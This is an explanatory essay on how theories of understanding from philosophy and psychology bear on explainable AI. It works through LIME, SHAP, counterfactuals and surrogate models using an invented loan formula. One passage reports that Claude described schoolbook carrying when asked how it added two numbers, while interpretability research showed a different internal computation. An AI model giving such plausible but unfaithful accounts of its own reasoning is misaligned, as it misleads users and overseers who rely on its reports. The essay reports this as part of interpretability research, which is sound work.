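# How theories of understanding from philosophy and psychology inform explainable AI

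## Explanation methods and why understanding matters to them

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field that develops methods to help people understand AI systems and their outputs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman et al., 2019) describes a first generation of this work in the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers tried to make rule-based programs state their goals and strategies in words. Those programs had rules to report. Most current systems learn from data instead, and their developers usually cannot tell by inspecting them why they produced a given output.

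Whether an explanation method helps people understand depends partly on how people understand things, which philosophers and psychologists have long studied. Philosophers study what a person must grasp or be able to do to understand something, and whether understanding can include false beliefs. Psychologists run experiments on which explanations people look for and prefer, what people learn from them, and how often people misjudge how much they have learned.

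### Why trained models are opaque

Programmers decide what ordinary software does. A food delivery app has a button for tipping the driver because somebody put it there. In machine learning, developers choose a general structure, supply data, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data well enough. Nobody picks the individual numbers or labels what they stand for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Anthropic's staff have access to all of the billions of computations behind each word Claude writes, but the company's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that they still do not understand how the model does most of what it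 does.

An algorithm can be hard to understand without being secret, though the two problems often occur together. Mueller and colleagues list four problems identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten. A lender may keep its algorithm confidential. An algorithm that is open to inspection may be too complex for a layperson to follow. It may use information in a rationally justifiable way and still reach unreasonable or discriminatory decisions. Finally, a person may understand how the algorithm works but still want to know how it squares with the law or with morality. Mueller and colleagues identify complexity as the problem XAI might help with. An explanation method cannot fix the legal problem of a lender that refuses to disclose anything.

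### An invented loan decision

The following example is invented, and small enough to check by hand. A lender's model scores each applicant by the formula

s = I − 2D − D·M

where I is income and D is debt, both in thousands, and M is the number of missed payments. The lender approves any applicant with s ≥ 10. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two missed payments. Her score is 40 − 20 − 20 = 0, and the lender refuses her.

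Only the last term is complicated, because it makes the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. A missed payment lowers an applicant's score by one point for every thousand she owes, so this applicant loses ten points and a person without debt loses none. A real system would have thousands or millions of learned numbers and many interacting features, so nobody could write it out on one line. Because we know how the toy model works, we can check each explanation against it.

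Lending is a natural example because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires a bank that denies a loan to be able to give a clear and understandable reason (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*). Amodei goes further and says that opacity is a legal barrier to using such models in mortgage assessments at all.

### The main families of methods

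Surveys classify explanation methods in a few ways. Some models need no separate explanation because people can read them directly. For the others, researchers produce post-hoc explanations after training, without changing the model. An explanation can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. A model-agnostic method needs only pairs of inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method also uses the model's inner structure. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) write that model-agnostic methods work on any model but tend to be less efficient, less accurate and less detailed.

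The lender's formula is an inherently interpretable model, as are small decision trees and short lists of rules. Such a model is its own explanation, so the two cannot differ. Size limits how easily people can follow these models, since a tree with ten thousand branches is no easier to follow than a neural network. Langer and colleagues point out that even transparent models may be useful only to people with some expertise. They also think interpretability can reduce accuracy, while Longo and colleagues cite scholars who hold that opaque models perform only marginally better than classical methods. This claim matters most in fields like finance where the data come in tables.

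When a model is too complex to read, a researcher can build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it, and read that instead. A surrogate may cover the whole model, as when a decision tree learns to reproduce a network's answers, or only cases close to a particular one, as in the popular method LIME. For applicants close to the refused one, the formula I − 4D − 10M + 20 gives almost the same scores as the lender's and has no product term. It becomes inaccurate for applicants who differ more. For one with an income of 40, a debt of 2 and five missed payments, it gives 2, a refusal, while the lender's formula gives 26. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) therefore asks anyone who uses a surrogate to measure its error, for instance by how well the two models agree in ranking cases. The philosopher Andrés Páez is more enthusiastic, and in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence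 (XAI)* (2020) he calls simpler interpretative models the best route to understanding both a model and a single decision.

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. For the refused applicant, income added 40 points, debt on its own took away 20, and the combination of debt and missed payments took away another 20, which the method has to divide between the two. SHAP, probably the best-known attribution method, uses a rule from game theory that splits those 20 points evenly. If the starting point is a blank applicant with zero for every feature, SHAP gives +40 for income, −30 for debt and −10 for missed payments. A different starting point would give different numbers for the same decision.

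For images, attribution produces a saliency map, which highlights the regions that mattered. Longo and colleagues give the standard example of success, in which a classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs, and the highlighted watermark made the problem obvious. In another of their examples, a map highlights a young man's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult", but the viewer still cannot tell whether the whiteness or the smile mattered.

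A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. The refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of 50, a debt of 7.5, or one missed payment instead of two, since each change lifts her score to exactly 10. All three statements are true, and none requires the lender to reveal the formula. Each also answers the contrastive question "why refusal rather than approval?" Approval here is the foil, the alternative the person asking has in mind. The choice among true counterfactuals is a practical one. For a bank customer, *Explainability Fact Sheets* prefers a statement about the number of active loans to one about age, because the customer can pay off a loan before reapplying but has no control over their age.

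Example-based explanations use other cases to explain a decision. A lender might show a refused applicant a prototype, meaning a typical member of the group it turns down, or the most similar applicant it approved, say one with the same income and debt and a single missed payment. A large part of the appeal of these explanations is that they require no mathematics. However, the viewer has to work out which similarities and differences affected the decision. This is easy when each case has three features, but two people may well draw different conclusions from the same pair of photographs, or from a pair of medical records with hundreds of entries.

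Unlike the post-hoc methods above, mechanistic interpretability requires looking inside the model. It tries to identify a network's internal components and what they do. Researchers look for features, which here means patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, not inputs such as income. They also look for circuits, the connections through which features act on one another. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, they found that features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the output changed to Sacramento. An intervention like this is much better evidence than a correlation that the features affect the answer. In March 2025, the method still captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and a person needed a few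 hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. In a network that had learned the lender's formula, the equivalent would be finding the part that multiplies debt by missed payments.

With a language model, it is much easier to ask the model to explain itself. The reply will be fluent but may be wrong. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers had found two parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other computing its last digit. Claude's answer was plausible, meaning that it would convince people, but not faithful, meaning that it did not accurately describe what the model computed. Suppose the lender used a language model to write its refusal letters, and the applicant read that two missed payments exceed the limit. She would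 probably believe it, but the formula contains no such limit, and a person without debt could miss any number of payments without penalty.

### From explanation to understanding to aim

An attribution score is a means to an end, and most of the field assumes a chain of steps connecting the two. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) explicitly hypothesize that good explanations help users form a good mental model, an internal picture of how the system works that they can use to predict it, and that a good mental model leads to appropriate trust and better performance with the system. Langer and colleagues set out a similar chain for a wider set of purposes. An explanation method provides information, a person engages with it and comes to understand the system better, and that understanding affects whether some aim is met. In their version, explanation methods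 achieve every other benefit through understanding.

The refused applicant's case shows how an explanation should lead to understanding, and understanding to action. She learns that she would have had the loan with one missed payment instead of two. From this she understands that her payment record and her debt together decided the case. If one of the missed payments is a clerical error, she now has grounds to contest the decision and knows which document to bring. A developer at the lender wants to fix the model, and so needs different information. The developer may notice from the formula that ten missed payments don't count against an applicant with no debt, and decide that this is a mistake. A regulator cares about the pattern across all applicants, and one person's counterfactual is almost useless for that.

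Langer and colleagues sort the people involved into users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, and collect 29 aims from more than 100 publications. For the most popular aim, calibrating users' trust, they list more than 60 publications that propose a benefit from XAI without testing it. Of the publications with data, two found the benefit, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. As of 2021, then, the field had adopted the chain well before it had much evidence for it.

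The last link, from understanding to aim, does not always hold. Langer and colleagues distinguish knowing whether a system has a property, such as fairness, from the system's having it. An explanation can provide that knowledge and may show somebody what to change, but it cannot by itself make an unfair lender fair. Better understanding can even work against some aims. A user who learns where a system fails may trust it less, which would disappoint a vendor who hoped explanations would win customers over but help anyone who wanted trust to match reliability. An applicant who knows exactly how the score works could also game it.

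The link from information to understanding is the one designers most easily take for granted. Hoffman and colleagues write that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction", and what counts as one depends on what the listener already knows and needs. Technical detail that helps an expert developer can leave a novice worse off. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires that the information a self-explaining system provides contribute to the understanding of any representative member of the target group. Zhong (2026), whose *GFGE* framework describes how methods generate explanations, insists that whether the recipient understands is an empirical question, which making information about a model visible does not settle.

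Spelling out the links helps to locate a failure. If the refused applicant still cannot contest the decision, the method may have produced the wrong information, she may not have understood it, or she may have understood it but have no one to appeal to. Only the first problem calls for a better algorithm. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to find out whether she understood, and both models are less developed on this point than they seem. Langer and colleagues accept that understanding comes in different kinds and degrees but leave it to philosophers to say what it consists in. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, regard the lack of clarity about what it means to understand an AI system as an obstacle to progress in the field.

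## What it means to understand an AI system

Philosophers distinguish understanding-why, which is understanding why a particular thing happened, from objectual understanding, which is understanding a whole system or subject through how its parts depend on one another. The refused applicant wants to understand why the lender turned her down, while a developer at the lender wants to understand the model. Many post-hoc methods explain a single decision without showing how the model works, in the hope that people can gain the first kind of understanding without the second.

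### Whether anyone can understand a decision without the model

Understanding why something happened takes more than knowing why it happened. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* gives the example of a man who has often heard from serious sources that greenhouse gases are warming the earth, but has never thought about how they do it. He knows why the earth is warming, but he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption the size of Krakatoa's in 1883. Philosophers widely agree that a person who has memorized a correct explanation but can't reason with it doesn't understand it. The refused applicant is in that position if her letter lists "debt and missed payments" and she can't tell whether paying off half her debt would have helped.

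Páez then draws on the philosopher Stephen Grimm, who argues that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a local scale. To answer what-if questions about global warming, for example, a person needs some grasp of the atmosphere's structure, chemistry and behaviour, which is objectual understanding of the wider subject. For machine learning, this means that nobody understands a decision without some grasp of the model that produced it. Philosophers have usually held that understanding-why has to rest on truths while objectual understanding may not have to, but Páez rejects that contrast too.

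Many explanation tools let a user change an input and see how the output changes, so the applicant could answer her what-if questions one at a time. Páez denies that this is genuine counterfactual reasoning, which he thinks draws on knowledge of how the model works. In his view, experimenting with inputs yields only generalizations with "a very weak inductive base".

The lender's formula, s = I − 2D − D·M with a cut-off of 10, illustrates what he has in mind. Suppose the applicant uses the lender's online form to try different incomes and numbers of missed payments, always entering her own debt of 10. She finds that approval takes an income of 30 with no missed payments, 40 with one, 50 with two and 60 with three. She concludes that each missed payment adds 10 to the income a person needs, and every further trial confirms it. Her brother has an income of 40, a debt of 2 and five missed payments.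 By her rule the missed payments alone add 50, so she tells him not to apply. The lender would easily approve him, because at a debt of 2 each missed payment adds only 2. She could not have learned this from her trials, since she kept the debt at 10 throughout.

However, her mistake came from too few trials, and she could have avoided it without seeing the formula. With only three features, she could have found the pattern in an afternoon if she had varied the debt as well. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion combinations, so Páez is right that a person testing inputs by hand won't get far with a large model. But the simpler surrogate models he favours often start from the same kind of evidence. A computer feeds thousands of inputs to the opaque model, records the outputs, and condenses them into something a person can understand. LIME does this for inputs similar to a single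 case, yet he classes it with the methods that offer only functional explanations. His argument supports a more modest conclusion than the one he draws, which is that to understand a decision, a person needs to know how the output depends on the inputs over some range of cases that includes hers, and that how she learns this matters less.

### Whether functional understanding is enough

A person with functional understanding knows what a system does with its inputs or what it is for, but not how it works inside. The idea comes from psychology, and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld contrast it with mechanistic understanding in a chapter that Páez draws on. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has connected the buzzer to a power source, but also because its owner set it to wake her. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue that a person can understand this purpose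 while being insensitive to information about the circuit. Someone who knows the purpose also knows what the clock is supposed to do, which she could not learn from the wiring alone.

There is some evidence that people find functional thinking easier and often favour it. In experiments by Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), people who understood a property through its function were more likely to extend it to other things with the same function. Páez infers that users who understand a model functionally will find it easier to conclude that similar inputs produce similar decisions.

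The word "functional" has a somewhat different meaning in XAI. For the alarm clock, it refers to a purpose. For an opaque model, it covers both the purpose and the relation between features and decisions, and many model-agnostic methods provide only the relation. A loan applicant might know that the model predicts who will repay but not how it treats missed payments, or know exactly what would get her approved but not what the score is meant to predict. She can judge whether a decision is a mistake only if she knows the purpose. Findings about clocks therefore don't automatically apply to someone given a list of influential features.

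Páez thinks researchers who aim for functional understanding partly give up on explaining why a model does what it does, and end up trusting it as people once trusted an oracle. His most practical worry is that patterns in past data can stop holding. Suppose an outage at a payments company causes thousands of people to miss an instalment. A loan officer who knows only that the model has been accurate so far has no reason to doubt next month's scores. An officer who knows that the model multiplies missed payments by debt can predict that it will wrongly mark down the people who owe the most. Páez also fears that designers who tailor functional explanations to users' preferences will oversimplify. He argues that if a decision does unexpected harm, nobody can use a record of past accuracy to assign responsibility for it.

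These are good objections to functional understanding when the user knows little more than the system's track record. But to foresee the effect of the outage, the officer needs only the formula relating inputs to outputs. If a neural network had learned that formula exactly, she could answer every question about debt and missed payments without knowing which parts of the network do the multiplying. Knowledge of the network's internals becomes important when no summary of its inputs and outputs is reliable, for instance because unfamiliar cases keep turning up, or when someone has to repair the network.

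On the contrary view, most users need only functional understanding. Páez accepts this for book and film recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and the rule "if you liked x, you might like y" satisfies everyone except the developer. He bases this exception on his view that trust depends on a person's interests, goals, resources and attitude to risk. But if the stakes determine how much understanding users need, the exception is hard to limit to recommendations, because many decisions matter more than choosing a film but less than getting a mortgage. Even a mortgage applicant may only want to know what to change to get approved.

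In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2025) divide understanding into comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. Either can be shallow or deep. A native English speaker uses "I am reading" and "I read" correctly but usually can't explain the choice, so she has deep enabledness and shallow comprehension. Someone who has read a great deal about hand spinning, but doesn't know how fast to draw out the fibre or when to stop the wheel, has deep comprehension and shallow enabledness. Buschmeier and colleagues think such cases are rare, and that nobody reaches the deepest enabledness without a good deal of comprehension.

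They then imagine a customer who applies for a loan on a bank's website and is refused. She asks why her income or the length of the loan led to a refusal rather than an approval, changes her entries, and asks again. She learns that the inputs may not act independently, and that small changes to several can work better than a large change to one. With our lender, an income of 42 and a debt of 8 would have been enough for approval, but with a change to income alone, income would have had to reach 50. Eventually she can predict the bank's decisions and choose a loan she can get.

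Páez would call what the customer has learned a set of weak generalizations, while Buschmeier and colleagues call it deepening enabledness that gives her some control over her finances. Both descriptions may fit, since she can plan her own application well and still give her brother bad advice. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it does not show how many customers would get this far. It also assumes that the customer already knows how to interpret counterfactual explanations and use them systematically, and Buschmeier and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of XAI leaves the customer wholly responsible for reaching understanding.

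### Understanding as a set of abilities

Everyone in this dispute judges understanding by what a person can do with it, and some philosophers base their accounts of understanding on such abilities. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills lists the abilities of a person who understands why something is so. She can follow somebody else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also infer the outcome from the reasons and the reasons from the outcome, both in the case at hand and in cases that are similar but not identical. If the applicant understands her refusal in this sense, she can tell that the lender would refuse someone with the same income and payment record and a debt of 12, and say why. Reciting an explanation isn't enough to handle similar cases, but a person can handle them by grasping how the model behaves around one decision, without grasping the whole model. A good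 local surrogate supplies roughly that.

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks count a scientific theory as intelligible to a scientist if she can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules sees immediately that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Similarly, someone who finds the lender's formula intelligible sees without arithmetic that missed payments can't hurt a person with no debt and hurt other people more the more they owe.

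This is a stricter demand than simulatability, the degree to which a person can predict a model's output for a given input. With a calculator and enough patience, almost anyone could predict all the lender's decisions without noticing that missed payments don't count against applicants who have no debt. For de Regt, intelligibility depends on the person's skills as well as on the theory. The developer may see the pattern in the formula, while the applicant would need a graph. If he is right, it is a mistake to call decision trees, or any other type of model, interpretable without saying for whom.

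Speith and colleagues collected abilities like these from philosophy, psychology, education research and the study of how people work with machines. They sorted the ones relevant to AI systems into six clusters.

| Cluster | What the person can do | With the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what an output or an explanation refers to | She reads a score of 0 as a refusal |
| Assessing | Judge whether something about the system is inadequate | She notices that the lender counted a payment she had made on time |
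| Predicting | Anticipate the output for a given input | She expects approval for a debt-free person with an income of 12 |
| Intervening | Work back from a goal to a change that achieves it | She finds that one missed payment fewer is enough |
| Explaining | Describe the causes or parts behind an output | She says that her debt magnified the effect of the missed payments |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system and how they meet its requirements | She writes a new formula that treats debt-free applicants differently |

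They arrange the clusters as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, intervening and explaining side by side in the middle, and designing at the top. Abilities higher up tend to be harder to acquire, but the order isn't strict. For example, a statistician with no experience of lending might be able to explain a score fully but not assess whether the refusal was reasonable.

A person can learn to predict a system's behavior by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing what causes it. The trial-and-error knowledge that Páez distrusts therefore counts here as real but modest understanding. Intervening usually requires knowing which variables to change. A complete explanation comes close to a design, because describing every part of a system and every interaction more or less amounts to writing its blueprint. Training a neural network isn't designing it in this sense, because the developer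 never specifies how the trained network works.

### What four people need from one model

Speith and colleagues want an explanation method to give people whichever ability their purpose requires, so not everyone needs to reach the top of the pyramid. Even for the same loan decision, people with different purposes need very different abilities.

The refused applicant first has to recognize what the lender has sent her. She may not recognize a saliency map or a table of correlations if she has never seen one and it has no label. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to such decisions need informed self-advocacy, which includes navigating a system of rules to reach their own goals and holding decision-makers accountable. To reach her goal, the applicant has to predict and intervene, and a counterfactual explanation is well suited to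 this. To hold the lender accountable, she has to assess the refusal, and feature attribution can help by showing which information counted against her.

She would go wrong if she used one method for the other's purpose. Clearing both missed payments would add 20 points to her score, and clearing one is enough. But SHAP, starting from a blank applicant, assigned −10 of her score to missed payments, so she could easily think that clearing both would add only 10. An attribution divides up the score she received and doesn't predict what she would have received with another record. Neither method can show her whether a lender should judge people by missed payments at all, so somebody at the lender has to give her reasons for that.

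The loan officer may be that person. She only has to recognize the output if she just passes decisions on, but if she has to answer for them, she must be able to assess a decision and explain it to the customer. A local surrogate would let her say that, for people in roughly this applicant's position, each missed payment lowers the score by about ten points. She also has to know that this isn't true for people with little debt, or she will repeat the mistake about the brother. When the lender uses a formula this short, she can get the explanation directly from the model and doesn't need the surrogate.

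EU law requires people in the officer's position to understand the system they oversee. The AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, and under Article 14 a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Most of these are abilities, which suits the approach of Speith and colleagues, but the Act doesn't define how much understanding is proper. The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Credit scoring falls under the earlier date.

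An auditor checking the lender for fairness has to assess the pattern across all applicants and predict whether it will last. Explaining decisions one at a time would be far too slow. She would do better with a surrogate for the whole model, or with tests on a wide range of inputs. The training data may also help. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) lists access to the data among the ways of helping people understand a machine, because it can expose biases or show how the model came to learn what it did. If hardly any debt-free borrower in the lender's records had ever missed a payment, the auditor would see why the model never learned to penalize one.

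To close that gap, the developer has to intervene on the model itself. She could subtract another five points per missed payment, so that a debt-free person with ten missed payments would lose 50 points. But the same change would lower the refused applicant's score from 0 to −10, and some borderline applicants would lose their loans, so she has to predict the side effects too. In a neural network, she would first need mechanistic interpretability to find the part to change. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects black-box models for high-stakes decisions and wants developers to build interpretable ones instead, which amounts to demanding that somebody be able to design the system in the strong sense.

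### Whether abilities amount to understanding

In *Understanding as Representation Manipulability* (2013), Wilkenfeld argues that to understand a thing is to have a mental representation of it that one could modify in small ways to draw useful inferences about it or to act on it. On this account, what a person manages to do in practice is only a sign of her understanding, and she can understand without showing it. A loan officer who loses her speech after a stroke can no longer explain why a loan was refused, but she may understand the refusal as well as she did before. Similarly, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan finds it more plausible that abilities follow from interpretability than that interpretability consists in them.

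Speith and colleagues reply that they are not trying to define understanding. They want a notion that researchers can observe and use, and they point out that people often need the ability itself. An officer who grasps the refusal but can't put it into words is no help to the applicant. The reply is convincing for the officer but less so for the applicant. She might fail a test of intervening because she can't afford to pay off her debt, even though she knows that paying it off would get her the loan. A fair test would check whether she knows what has to change, regardless of whether she can change it. But that test would measure an inference she draws from her picture of the model, which is very close to what Wilkenfeld had in mind.

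Accounts that locate understanding in the mind also have a weakness. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Few people would say she understands the law. Chen and colleagues mainly ask whether machines understand anything, but they extend their framework to people's understanding of machines, and one of their thought experiments applies to both.

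In one thought experiment, two systems predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP retrieves measurements stored in a table and gets 83% of the answers on a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance from a Newtonian formula that ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding consists in doing well on the test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If the score is only evidence of something inside the system, EQUATION may have the deeper understanding despite its lower score. Someone who thinks understanding consists in abilities can also favour EQUATION, because it can calculate distances for times that aren't in LOOK-UP's table.

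One loan officer might have memorized a few hundred of an AI system's past decisions, while another has a rough idea of the formula it uses. The first may well score higher on familiar cases. Researchers who test people only on decisions they have already seen explained can't distinguish memorization from a rough grasp of the formula.

Luck and parroting raise a more basic doubt than memorizing, which is at least reliable within its range. They can make someone look able when she isn't. The lender's model has two outputs, so a person who guesses at random will get three cases right one time in eight. If the lender refuses nine applicants in ten, anyone who always answers "refused" will be right 90% of the time. A person could also repeat the words of an explanation without following them. Speith and colleagues answer that the test is at fault, because a lucky guess isn't a prediction and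 parroting isn't explaining. A tester should have people rephrase the explanation and predict a range of counterfactual cases, and should not rely on people's own reports of how well they understand. Someone guessing at random would get ten evenly balanced cases right about one time in a thousand.

This rules out luck, but reliance on a tool is harder to exclude. An officer could type every question into a dependable explanation program and read out the reply. She would do well on new cases, and the program would rephrase on request. Chen and colleagues distinguish a system that has access to a tool from the larger system that the two form together. Here, the officer and her program together may be good enough to answer applicants' questions, but they are not enough for oversight, because the officer has nothing of her own to check the program against.

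Krishnan proposes, more radically, to stop pursuing understanding and pursue the practical aims directly. She argues that terms like explainability and understanding are so hard to define that using them does more harm than good. Anyone worried about discrimination can compare the lender's approval rates for different groups without understanding the formula. A good appeals procedure would catch a wrongly recorded payment whether or not the applicant knew how much the payment affected the decision.

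Speith and colleagues give two reasons for continuing to consider understanding. First, the same gaps recur across many aims. Being able to assess decisions helps an applicant contest a refusal, an officer oversee the system and a developer find faults, so this ability is worth describing once, separately from those aims. Second, even when a system meets an aim, people may need an explanation to find out that it does. Some aims also include understanding, as human oversight does when the law requires the overseer to understand the system.

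Krishnan's advice is sensible where a direct test exists and conditions are stable. But approval rates describe past applicants, so they can become a poor guide when different people apply. If the lender starts advertising to graduates with large student debts, an auditor can't learn much from last year's rates about how it will treat them. If she knows that the model multiplies debt by missed payments, she can predict that a single missed payment will count against these graduates far more than it did against last year's applicants.

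## Whether an inaccurate model of a system can help people understand it

A surrogate model is easier to read than the model it imitates because its designer has left things out or changed them, so some of what it implies about the original is false. Scientists routinely use theories they know to be wrong in places, and philosophers of science have long asked whether people can understand something through falsehoods. Understanding is called factive if it requires truth. Few philosophers think truth is irrelevant to understanding, but they disagree about how much of what a person relies on must be true.

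### How much truth understanding requires

Suppose a man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard uses this example to show that someone who is wrong about the cause of an event doesn't understand why it happened. On the strictest view, which is a generalization from cases like this, everything a person bases their understanding on must be true.

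Two popular claims, if accepted without qualification, imply that a falsehood cannot help a person understand. The first is Carl Hempel's requirement that the statements in a scientific explanation be true. Without it, phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would still explain fire. The second is that understanding depends on explanation. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites Michael Strevens, for whom explanation is essential to scientific understanding, and Kareem Khalifa, who thinks philosophers can restate everything important about scientific understanding in terms of explanation. But Strevens qualifies the claims, because he thinks a false assumption in a model can correctly show scientists that some factor makes no difference.

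The strict position is hard to reconcile with how scientists work. An engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed relies on a theory that is strictly speaking false, and Páez finds it implausible that this alone keeps her from understanding the collapse. Moderate factivists such as Jonathan Kvanvig and Moti Mizrahi require only the central propositions to be true. On their view, if the engineer concludes that a joint carried more load than it could bear, that must be true, but the minute errors in Newton's equations don't prevent her from understanding the collapse.

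Catherine Elgin rejects the truth requirement for understanding entirely. An idealization is a deliberate falsehood in a model that helps people grasp what the model represents. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as tiny elastic balls that don't attract one another, though no such molecules exist. Elgin calls idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and doesn't expect better science to eliminate them. She thinks a model only has to be "true enough", which can mean that it is approximately true, or that its errors don't matter or arise only in cases its users don't care about. A subway map straightens the tunnels and changes the distances, but if the lines, stations and interchanges are right, passengers can use it to plan journeys, although an engineer digging a new tunnel would need a different map.

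For surrogate models, the moderate position and Elgin's differ less than they seem to. A moderate factivist has to decide which propositions are central, which seems hard to do without asking what the person wants to understand. So on both positions, the practical question is whether the surrogate's falsehoods affect what that person wants to understand.

### How LIME builds a surrogate

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published it in 2016. To explain one output, it chooses the surrogate g that minimizes

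L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to be explained and x is the case in question. LIME picks g from a class of readable models, usually linear formulas. The function π_x gives more weight to sample cases that more closely resemble x. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x by summing the weighted squared differences between their outputs. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the number of features g uses. LIME thus accepts some error in return for a shorter explanation.

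For the refused applicant, x is an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two missed payments, and f is the lender's formula, s = I − 2D − D·M. LIME generates hypothetical applicants by altering her details, then scores each one with the lender's model. It normally uses thousands of random samples, but six well-chosen ones are enough here. Two differ from her only in income, at 38 and 42, and score −2 and 2, so each extra thousand of income adds one point. The other four keep her income but change both her debt and her missed payments.

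| Debt | Missed payments | Lender's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | −20 | −18 |

The lender's scores average 8 for a debt of 8 and −8 for a debt of 12, so each thousand of debt costs about four points. They average 10 with one missed payment and −10 with three, so each missed payment costs about ten. The best linear formula is therefore the surrogate given earlier:

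g = I − 4D − 10M + 20

It misses each of these four scores by two points. If every sample has a weight of 1, the loss is 16, and no other linear formula has a smaller loss on these samples.

The surrogate gives the refused applicant a score of 0, as the lender does. It is also right that an income of 50, a debt of 7.5 or a single missed payment would have got her the loan. The difference between the two formulas explains why:

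s − g = (D − 10)(2 − M)

This is zero for anyone with the same debt or the same number of missed payments as her, so she can trust the surrogate about a change of any size to just one of them.

The surrogate can mislead people who differ from the original applicant in both debt and missed payments. For example, an applicant with an income of 55, a debt of 20 and no missed payments has a true score of 15, so the lender approves her, but the surrogate gives her −5, a refusal. The surrogate deducts four points per thousand of debt for everybody, while the lender deducts four for people with two missed payments and two for people with none. The surrogate would also approve a person with no income, debt or missed payments, because its constant alone gives her 20 points.

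The surrogate can also be wrong about cases closer to the original one. Suppose the refused applicant's income falls to 33, but she has reduced her debt to 8 and cleared one missed payment. The surrogate gives her 11 and the lender gives her 9, so if she relied on the surrogate, she would apply again and be turned down.

The complexity penalty can mislead the applicant more. If the lender's letter has room for only two features, LIME has to drop one. On these six samples, dropping debt would add 256 to the loss and dropping missed payments would add 400, but dropping income would add only 8, because the samples varied income so little. LIME would therefore leave out income, and the applicant would not learn that an extra 10 of income would have got her the loan.

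### The objection that post-hoc explanations are rationalizations

Boris Babic and colleagues (2021) call the apparent advantage of explainable AI "fool's gold". They argue that post-hoc explanations give reasons after the fact, which may not be the actual reasons for the output or have any causal relation to it. Such explanations give readers "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the black box better. Cynthia Rudin had argued in 2019 that such explanations must be wrong, because if a surrogate agreed with the original model in every case, nobody would need the original.

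Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates this as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation consists of a model that doesn't compute the same function as the original.
2. That model is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

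It follows that post-hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding. Babic and colleagues make a stronger claim, but Fleisher chose this version because it is easier to defend.

He accepts the first two premises. The loan surrogate illustrates both, since it has no product term and refuses someone the lender would approve. He rejects the third premise because many scientific models have the same two defects and still help people understand. Vampire bats, for example, feed neighbours that have failed to find a meal. Biologists explain this with a game in which pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to share. They assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove the effects of chance and make the long-term benefit of sharing visible.

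Fleisher finds three benefits of such idealizations in LIME. First, LIME produces a linear formula simple enough for a person to work out with pen and paper. Second, it flags features that make no difference by setting their weights to zero. Third, it focuses on the patterns people care about and ignores others that are just as real, such as the effect of drastic changes that an applicant is unlikely to make. Fleisher regards these benefits as signs of a useful idealization rather than proof, since a crude error can also make a model simple. They count only if the surrogate also predicts well.

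One of his examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. LIME's linear surrogate bore little resemblance to the network's calculation, but developers could learn from it that the classifier would fail on a husky in the snow.

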